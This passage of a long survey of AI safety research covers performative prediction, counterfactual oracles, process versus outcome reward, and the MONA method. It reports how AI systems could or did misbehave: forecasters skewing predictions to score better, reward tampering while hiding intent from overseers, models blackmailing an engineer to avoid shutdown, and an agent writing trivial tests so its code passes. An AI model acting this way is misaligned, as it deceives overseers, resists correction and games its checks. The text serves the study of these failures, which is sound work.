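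The answer may change as developers do more training after the first stage. Programs that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so reward can produce capable planning without drawing on human characters. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their model predicted behavior no worse after developers greatly expanded such training in 2025, but they expect that a much larger expansion could weaken it. They suggest it might fail first on tasks that have no examples in human text, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic about relying on characters to make superintelligent systems safe.

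## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts (2023–2024)

The conditioning proposal left open what happens when a forecast affects its own outcome. Economists discussed this problem long before language models. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes, if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction. Machine-learning researchers now call a prediction performative when publishing it changes the probability of the predicted outcome.

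The reply to Morgenstern established that a correct forecast exists. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that a predictor that tries to maximize its accuracy score generally would not give that forecast.

### Why accuracy can reward influence

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If the forecaster reports p, the expected squared error is

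(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the report is from the truth, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. The second term is largest when q is one half and disappears when the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the first term, so the best strategy is to report honestly. Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecaster can't affect q, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. If the report does affect q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event easier to predict.

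Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money when the forecast is high, so a reported probability p makes the actual probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

An honest report has to be correct after people have read it, which means that p = f(p). A report with this property is a fixed point. The only one here is 0.5, but other reports score better:

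| Reported probability | Actual probability after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The honest report scores worst. A predictor that maximizes its score will therefore report 0 or 1, which pushes the chance of a bank run to 10% or 90%. These two reports score equally well, but depositors would much prefer the report of 0.

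The slope of f, here 0.8, measures how strongly readers react. If the fixed point is exactly 0.5, an honest prediction has the lowest expected error when the slope is below one half. For other fixed points, exaggerating can lower the expected error even when readers react weakly. If f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, the fixed point is 0.8, and reporting it gives an expected error of 0.16. Reporting 0.95 makes the actual probability about 0.84 and lowers the expected error to about 0.149.

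Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a bank where people react to the forecast in a more complicated way, so that 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that publishing any of these forecasts makes a run exactly that likely. By their formula, none of the three scores best under squared error. A forecast of 100% does, although publishing it makes a run only 94.6% likely.

### What a better scoring rule can achieve

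No strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed a pattern of influence whose only fixed point is that one, but under which some dishonest report scores better. This happens even when the slope is below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast shifts the true probability by a smaller amount. They also showed that when a smooth pattern of influence is drawn at random, there is zero probability that a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 gives the best score, under conditions that stop the draw from concentrating on special cases.

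They then bounded the size of the error. For squared error with two possible outcomes, the best-scoring report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |p − ½|

where L is the steepest slope of f. In the example with a slope of 0.25, the bound for a report of 0.95 is 0.1125, which is exactly the gap between the report and the truth. If L is below 1, the report also lies within L/(1 − L) · |p − ½| of the fixed point. Predictors with little influence therefore can't be far wrong.

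When there are only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows L can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But every such rule punishes some errors far more than others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained this way might predict badly where errors are only lightly punished. The rule would still favor the highest or lowest fixed point over those in between.

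With three or more outcomes, no proper rule, even an impractical one, can reduce the error below a certain minimum for a given L. When L is small, this minimum is at least proportional to L. Simulations tested five outcomes with 1,000 random linear patterns of influence. In the 948 that ran to completion, the best report was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. These are toy cases, but they suggest that the errors also occur outside specially constructed examples.

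Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits. The audits change the problem by giving the user another check on the forecaster.

### Which kinds of training reward influence

These theorems cover a predictor that maximizes its expected score and accounts for how its report will change the outcome. They do not show that training will produce one.

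Language-model pre-training in effect uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper, but it scores predictions only on text that already exists. Those predictions cannot change the text, so there is no influence to reward and the theorems do not apply.

A developer could instead publish forecasts, wait for the outcomes and train on those. The result depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient training treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast toward it. With the slope of 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 leads to a run 82% of the time. If the next forecast is 0.82, the chance falls to 75.6%, and repeated updates approach the fixed point of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues describe conditions under which this kind of training reaches honest reports. The theorems cover a different case, in which reinforcement learning compares reports by the scores they receive after publication.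 It then credits each report with its effect on the outcome and learns to report 0 or 1.

An honest forecast can still produce a bad outcome. For the bank with three fixed points, a forecast that starts above 60% moves toward 90% with repeated updates, even though nothing in training favors a run. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect events, but found that these predictions are often undesirable.

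Training on past data also doesn't settle how the predictor will behave after release. Hudson (2024) pointed out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might learn to search for the report with the highest expected score. On archived data, this search would find honest reports, but after release it could find reports that change events. This is a version of the hidden-goal objection in which the goal is the score itself. Selecting among models can also create the incentive to change events. If a company trains ten models on archives, publishes forecasts from all of them and keeps the most accurate model, it may keep the one that was best at making its forecasts come true.

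### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson looked for a way to make a predictor honest even if it maximizes its score. In this approach, the reader asks for a separate forecast for each action they might take. Because each forecast assumes a particular action, it can't change the outcome by changing that action. But the predictor can still influence which action the reader chooses.

Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a predictor scores better by misreporting. A project has a 50% chance of success under action A and a 25% chance under action B, and the reader takes whichever action has the higher reported chance. The logarithmic rule gives the predictor the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happens. If the predictor reports accurately, the reader takes A and the expected score is about −0.69. If it falsely reports a 20% chance for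 A, the reader takes B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. The false report goes undetected because the reader never tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one predictor advises a reader who always takes the action that looks best. Rewarding the predictor according to how much the reader likes the outcome can work, but it requires a precise statement of what the reader wants, which predictors were supposed to make unnecessary.

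Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores add up to zero. If the reader takes an action that is easier to predict, every predictor's accuracy score rises equally and the gains cancel out. Suppose two predictors both report the false 20% for A. If either one switches to the true 50%, a reader who follows the more favorable forecast will take A. The accurate predictor then outscores the other by about 0.22, so neither has an incentive to keep reporting 20%.

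In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own reports. Hudson proved that if the reader judges each action by its most favorable forecast, then in every equilibrium the reader chooses the best action and the predictors forecast its outcome honestly. With two predictors, this also holds if the reader averages their forecasts, provided the reader's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Among scoring rules that don't favor any particular outcome, action or predictor, only zero-sum ones guarantee this result. Developers therefore can't expect ordinary accuracy training to provide that guarantee.

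The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. Forecasts for rejected actions are also less reliable, although a reader who sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions can reward honest forecasts for those as well. The descriptions of the actions must be detailed. If a professor asks which restaurant to visit without mentioning what to order, a forecast can influence what the professor eats. Detailed descriptions multiply the options, but the reader can compare one half of them with the other and repeat within the chosen half, so a million options require about 20 comparisons.

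In Hudson's experiments, small networks predicted eight outcomes for each of eight actions and were deliberately rewarded for influencing a simulated reader's choice. Without the zero-sum rule, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the reader's results stopped improving, whereas with the rule, overall accuracy and the reader's results both kept improving. The rule also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. When two slightly different versions of a network competed under the rule, manipulation fell faster and further than when the reward for influence was removed.

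The method works better for a single reader choosing from a list of options than for a bank run, where thousands of depositors react separately. The proof also assumes that each predictor tries only to maximize its own score. Two copies of a model with a shared hidden goal could agree on a false forecast, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong called his oracle, which receives a score only for unread answers, a counterfactual oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke 2017), a random event occasionally hides the answer from people. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, the designers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before they read what it wrote. The reward is

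R = I · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be when nobody sees its answer. Manipulating readers gains it nothing, because whenever there are readers its reward is already zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were published, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no one saw its predictions.

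The bank has the same problem. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle reports 10%, but under the original formula, publishing that forecast raises the chance to 18%. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who asks the question intends to read the reply. The objection is weaker when people want a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, someone who asks about future risks hopes to prevent what the oracle predicts, so it helps to know what would happen without the warning.

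The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in 100 stays hidden, 100 questions provide one training example. An automated system must be able to check the result without anyone tampering with it. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone still has to test the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

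Heitzig, like Bengio and colleagues in their 2026 work on Scientist AI, asks instead what will happen once people have read the answer. He argues that when several fixed points exist, choosing one is a way of acting on the world. His oracle therefore reports a range set by a fixed mathematical rule, so it has nothing to choose. If readers react regularly enough to ranges, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasts would approach. In the bank example, the range is 10% to 50%. Depositors would learn much less from this range than from a single number. To calculate it, the oracle must also estimate how they would react to many different answers.

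## The turn to training by reward, and why it revived the worry (2023–2025)

The proposal to condition language models assumed that the strongest models would be predictors. That was nearly true in 2023, when developers used human feedback mainly to shape a predictor's behavior. By 2025 they were also training models on long chains of reasoning with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever text leads to a correct result. They could instead have rewarded each step of the reasoning, which researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had already tried.

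### Rewarding steps or results

A language model that solves a math problem writes several steps and then an answer. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the answer, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found a mistake in the reasoning.

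In the outcome-based version, a model used five worked examples to generate 96 solutions to each problem, then trained on those with the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate human-written solutions. The researchers also trained reward models, networks that score solutions, and used them to choose among the 96 attempts or to guide further training.

| Training | How the answer is chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
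|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for each step | reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding answers alone gave nearly as many correct answers and needed 1 to 4 tokens of human labeling per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution, but the reasoning was worse. In one solution, the model correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days after stating that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was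 enough.

A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a valid step is easier than working out the answer. Training against this reward model reduced the trace error to 3.4%, about as low as training on step judgments did. They warned against expecting the same result elsewhere, because a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a customer may well lead to a higher satisfaction rating.

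Their safety argument for process supervision was about such cases. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction may learn to shift the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person rates each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The last row of the table is a small example of this myopic optimization, because the algorithm treated every step as a separate episode. Ngo's objection to myopic training applies here too, because a program can measure a computer chip layout's power consumption and area, but rating each design decision takes an expert.

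*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a larger advantage for process supervision on harder problems. OpenAI trained a reward model on human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When this model chose among many solutions written by a version of GPT-4, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and math exams that the models could not have seen in training, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also compared smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision did better at every amount of data.

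Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better. If that held generally, it would answer the objection that myopic training hurts performance. But they used the labels only to train a judge of finished solutions, and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore doesn't show what happens when a model is trained for a long time to score well with such a judge. The people labeling the steps also knew the correct final answer, which nobody would know for a task beyond human ability.

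### How step scores became outcome scores

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to score steps automatically. The usual method takes a partial solution, has a model complete it several times, and counts how often the completions reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight completions per step and counted a step as correct if at least one succeeded.

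The resulting judge was poor at finding mistakes. On a test that combines locating the first error with recognizing error-free solutions, it scored 40.1 out of 100 after training on 860,000 examples. A judge trained on 264,000 human-labeled examples scored 56.5, and one trained on another language model's opinions scored 46.5. When the task was to choose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with the automatic labels giving slightly better results than the human ones. Zhang and colleagues explained that completions measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is valid, so a wrong step gets credit if the model can recover from it, and a correct step gets none if the model can't continue from it.

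Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, made the connection to outcome training exact. They score a step by how much it changes the probability of a correct final answer:

A = P(success after the step) − P(success before the step)

Suppose a model starts with a 40% chance of solving a problem. Its first step raises the chance to 70%, its second lowers it to 50%, and its third completes a correct solution. Scoring each step by the change in that chance gives +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5, which add up to 0.6. Whatever steps the model takes, the total equals the final result (here 1) minus the starting chance (0.4). Setlur and colleagues showed that if the probabilities describe the model being trained, these scores produce exactly the same training update as rewarding the outcome alone.

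To gain anything from scoring individual steps, "Rewarding Progress" measured progress with a different model from the one being trained. Reinforcement learning then needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples as it did with outcome reward, and its accuracy was more than 6% higher. The aim was still to find correct final answers, and the paper accepted reinforcing trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps if they helped the search.

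The grocery agent obtains editing rights on Monday and deletes a receipt on Sunday. Obtaining the rights makes Sunday's reward more likely, so a progress score reinforces that action on Monday. The agent gets feedback every day, but its optimization horizon still extends to the end of the week. To keep the horizon short, Monday's score has to come from a judgment made without observing what such actions lead to, a requirement that MONA later made explicit.

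### Outcome reward at scale

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the clearest accounts of large-scale outcome training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pre-trained model and, for a version called R1-Zero, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer, plus one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then calculated

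advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and made everything in an above-average response more probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all use the right format, each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A useful idea and a pointless detour within the same correct response receive equal credit.

Over 10,400 rounds of training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a difficult high-school competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model took a vote among several attempts. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had shown it how. DeepSeek had deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it expected human patterns of thought to limit what the model could discover.

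DeepSeek also considered process reward models but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and a learned judge of steps led to reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned judges of final answers in math and coding for the same reason. When it later used reward models for general helpfulness, it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking. OpenAI had found an advantage for process supervision, but it did not carry over to a model trained against the judge at this scale.

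The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is also harder to apply to a model trained this way. DeepSeek set β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, to 0.001. By the ideal formula, one extra point of reward would then multiply an answer's relative weight by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Taken literally, this leaves only the highest-reward answers, in the same relative proportions as in the pre-trained model, which would still be a kind of conditioning. But DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 rounds, so the penalty held the model near its own recent behavior instead of human text. R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

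SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* said in June 2025 that laboratories still used much less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Its later *RL Environments and RL for Science* claimed that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, which would mean that 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that a major supplier of training data now did most of its work on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that such training lets models do tasks they previously could not do however long they reasoned, but that there is little data on how it scales.

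All of these models still began as predictors, and R1-Zero could already solve some competition problems before any training by reward. But it now seemed less likely that a developer could stop at prediction, or close to it, and still have one of the strongest systems.

### Why reward looked dangerous

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave the most developed argument that reward training leads to dangerous agents. It distinguishes ordinary reward hacking from reward tampering, where the system takes control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. It compares tampering to a bear trained with fish, which does tricks for the fish as a cub but can take them from the trainer's hands as an adult.

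An AI's reward is a number stored in a computer's memory. A system that understands this could conclude that every past success consisted of a high number appearing there, and that it would get more reward by writing the number itself than by doing tasks. Because humans would stop it if they noticed, it would have reason to behave well until it could prevent them from interfering, and then to protect its electricity supply and hardware. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under mild assumptions, such tampering is the best policy for maximizing long-term reward whenever it is possible.

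That result describes the best policy for obtaining reward, but it doesn't establish that training produces a system that pursues reward. One of Bengio and colleagues' own examples suggests that it may not. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the end. Like the cleaning robot that collected dust, it had learned a goal that matched the reward only during training. A system like this could still be dangerous, but it would have no particular reason to seize its reward counter.

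Most of the laboratory evidence available to Bengio and colleagues came from 2024. They cite Denison and others as showing that advanced models could carry out weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios, and note that one developer had seen unsuccessful attempts. They also cite Greenblatt and others for evidence that models trained with more computing power were more prone to misalignment and deception. These findings made the theoretical argument harder to dismiss. But larger models also undergo more pre-training, so this trend alone doesn't show that reward was the cause.

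An experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) better isolates the effect of reward. The insecure-code experiments had trained models on example answers, while this one used reinforcement learning on reasoning models and compared a grader that rewarded incorrect answers with one that rewarded correct answers. The models rewarded for incorrect answers became increasingly misaligned as training continued, including in areas unrelated to the questions. The only training signal was a number for each answer, and none of the training examples contained instructions to be malicious.

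### Reward or imitation

People deceive and blackmail one another and try to stay alive, and fiction often depicts machines that do the same. A model trained to predict text could learn these patterns before it receives any reward. Bengio and colleagues treat both imitation of humans and training by reward as routes to misaligned agents.

In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. The model's instructions were to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic considered two explanations. Either later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior came from pre-training and later training had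 failed to suppress it. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), the company concluded that pre-training was largely responsible.

Anthropic's researchers ran a smaller version of the later training on a smaller model, focusing on alignment data. The rate of misaligned behavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data had been ordinary conversations, without the tools that agents use.

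Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents or stories resembled the test. In another experiment, training on examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's reasoning about its values to the same examples reduced it to 3%.

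These results fit the imitation explanation, but they don't rule out a contribution from reward. Reducing the behavior with text doesn't prove that text caused it. The smaller training run mainly tested whether alignment data removes the behavior, not whether a large amount of outcome reward for coding or other long tasks adds to it. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but Anthropic had chosen training tasks that targeted harmlessness.

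To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary either the text or the later training while keeping the other fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models that differ in the text about AI in their pre-training data. One model's data included extra material about well-behaved AI, and another's had text about AI filtered out. These two models had the lowest rates of misalignment before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on each of three narrow datasets known to cause broad misalignment. All four became misaligned, and no choice of pre-training text gave consistent protection. Pre-training text can therefore set a model's usual behavior without determining how the model responds to later training.

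*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the reward in its experiment may have brought out a malicious character the model already had, because a reward is a single number and carries too little information to teach such a character from nothing. Models that had previously been trained only to be helpful became much more misaligned than models with safety training. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that later training selects among characters learned in pre-training.

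The evidence therefore does not support reinforcement learning as the general cause of the alarming results. Imitation currently explains the blackmail in a fictional office better. Reward is a more plausible cause where the unwanted behavior itself raises the score, as when DeepSeek's models learned to exploit their reward models over long training. A more decisive experiment would train copies of one pre-trained model on the same long tasks, some by outcome reward and some by imitating good solutions, then test both groups for deception that neither training method had directly taught.

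Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. The news site Silicon Canals drew attention to a footnote saying that Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was below 1% rather than zero, and that later models may have read descriptions of the test during pre-training. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on scenarios similar to the test, and it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that current models from the leading developers still sabotaged code and helped with fraud in some simulated settings.

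The dispute affects the restricted designs differently. Myopic optimization does not address a tendency the model learned in pre-training. Conditioning avoids training by reward, but the model still predicts people who deceive. Bengio and colleagues hoped to avoid both problems by training a system to explain why people say and do things, rather than to imitate them or act for reward.

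## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval: method and experiments (2025)

A developer who wants an agent can still train it with rewards, but over a short time horizon. Rohin Shah, who had defended myopic training against Ngo in 2020, and six colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a method for training language models. They called it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). They released the paper in January 2025 and presented it later that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

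Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing that a system is doing something bad and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages the behavior. This only works if someone can recognize the behavior as bad, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

### Hacks that take several steps

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, earning the reward requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the grocery agent plans to obtain editing rights and later delete a receipt.

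MONA addresses only multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues still consider this progress because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect and less harmful. An early step in a long plan can damage the tools that people use to judge later steps, and a long plan can lead to unprecedented situations that people judge poorly. A single action is less likely to do either, and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the harm an action can do.

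The MONA paper uses the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol to illustrate the problem. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so even a strategy that nobody understood could score well only by being good. When a reward is flawed, an incomprehensible strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may not be able to tell which. MONA gives up such strategies so that the agent's plans make sense to its overseer.

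### From later rewards to approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected sum of immediate and discounted later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a judgment by the overseer. In situation s, with r as the immediate reward, it favors the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

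On Monday, the grocery agent chooses which rice to buy and whether to obtain editing rights to the folder of receipts. Suppose γ is 1 and deleting the receipt for the sack on Sunday would restore the 8 points the agent lost by buying it. The overseer knows the household needs four small bags or one sack, and finds it slightly odd that a shopper wants to edit the folder.

| Action on Monday | Immediate reward | Later rewards | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
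|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a small bag | −3 | −9 | −9 | −12 | −12 |
| Buy the sack | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obtain editing rights | 0 | +8 | −1 | +8 | −1 |

Both methods teach the agent to buy the sack, but only ordinary training teaches it to obtain the rights. Under myopic training, the agent doesn't learn to request them if the overseer judges the request less useful than leaving the folder alone, even if the overseer doesn't suspect that the agent will delete anything. However, this agent learns to buy the sack only because the overseer foresees the savings.

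If the overseer waited for Sunday's total before approving, the approval for obtaining the rights could be +8 and the hack would return. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes from the reward from foresight that comes from optimization. A person who writes the reward decides which future benefits count, but an optimizer that adds up later rewards can find benefits no one thought of, including some no one would want.

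The method requires only a small change to existing training software. After the agent finishes an episode, the software cuts the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward unless the reward already includes it, and runs the usual update. Co-author David Lindner said in a podcast interview that human feedback on a chatbot's individual replies already works much like this (Filan (2025)). The change matters more for agents that work for a long time. Lindner suggested that a trainer might let such an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

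### What a MONA agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram to compare the incentives under the two objectives. In the grocery example, arrows lead from Monday's action to the folder that day, then to the folder on Tuesday, and so on until Sunday. Another arrow leads from each day's folder to that day's reward. By a criterion that Everitt and others published in 2021, an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a quantity its objective counts.

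Under ordinary training, the objective for Monday's action counts every reward through Sunday, so the action can affect the objective through every later state and reward. Under MONA, the objective counts only Monday's reward and approval. The action still changes what happens on Sunday, but those changes don't affect the objective. The theorem is that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate state, reward and approval, but no later state or reward.

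The agent can therefore still gain by misleading its approver. If it says it needs editing rights to correct a spelling mistake, and the overseer believes this and approves, training reinforces that explanation. But the agent gains nothing on Monday by making the overseer more gullible on Friday, because Friday's approval does not count toward Monday's action. So the theorem removes only the part of the evaluator objection in which a system gradually corrupts its judge for later benefit.

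The theorem describes the training objective and does not establish what a trained model will do. A model may have goals from earlier training, or from a character its developers gave it, and pursue a hack that MONA never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a model that reasons about its own goals and takes a single action that commits its future selves to them. Nothing in MONA rewards this, but a model that does well in other ways might happen to think like this. An agent may also stumble on the first part of a hack because it looks useful for another reason, and the rest may then take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues looked for assumptions that would rule this out and found none they were happy with.

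Filan raised Ngo's objection that a myopic learner can still do best by planning. Lindner accepted that the best possible policy under MONA might include a long-term hack. But he argued that training is unlikely to find it, because training improves a model through small changes, and the early steps toward a hack usually bring no reward. Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story in which an AI designs a chemical that would make the overseer slightly woozy and more generous with approval. The overseer imagines approving of the chemical later, takes this as a good sign and approves of it now. Each small step toward a stronger drug would then raise the AI's reward immediately. Lindner had no argument that this couldn't happen in the story. He thought such cases were rare, because they require the overseer to predict the good rating without noticing what is wrong with how it comes about.

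### Tests that the agent writes for itself

The paper compares MONA with ordinary training on three artificial tasks. In one, a language model solves programming problems and also writes the tests for its own solutions. This task represents work that people can't fully check, where they would have to rely on the AI to help define success.

The researchers assembled 1,149 simple Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 reliable tests that were not used to compute the reward. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time. In the first step, it read a problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. In the second, it wrote a program.

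A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these held and 0 if neither did. The rating criteria did not include how well the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, so ordinary training gave the agent a strong incentive to write tests that were easy to pass.

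Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program reinforce the tests written in the first step. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the problems and the model's random choices.

The agents trained in the ordinary way earned more reward but wrote programs that did worse on the reliable tests. On a problem that asked for a sorted list of numbers, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, so it passed the test, which was correct, without being able to sort anything. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that called Python's sorting function, which saved another 0.016 points. Later in training, the agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the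 same answer. The MONA agent called the sorting function and kept improving on the reliable tests.

The two agents had begun to differ earlier, when both still wrote reasonable programs and before the training scores showed anything wrong. On a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

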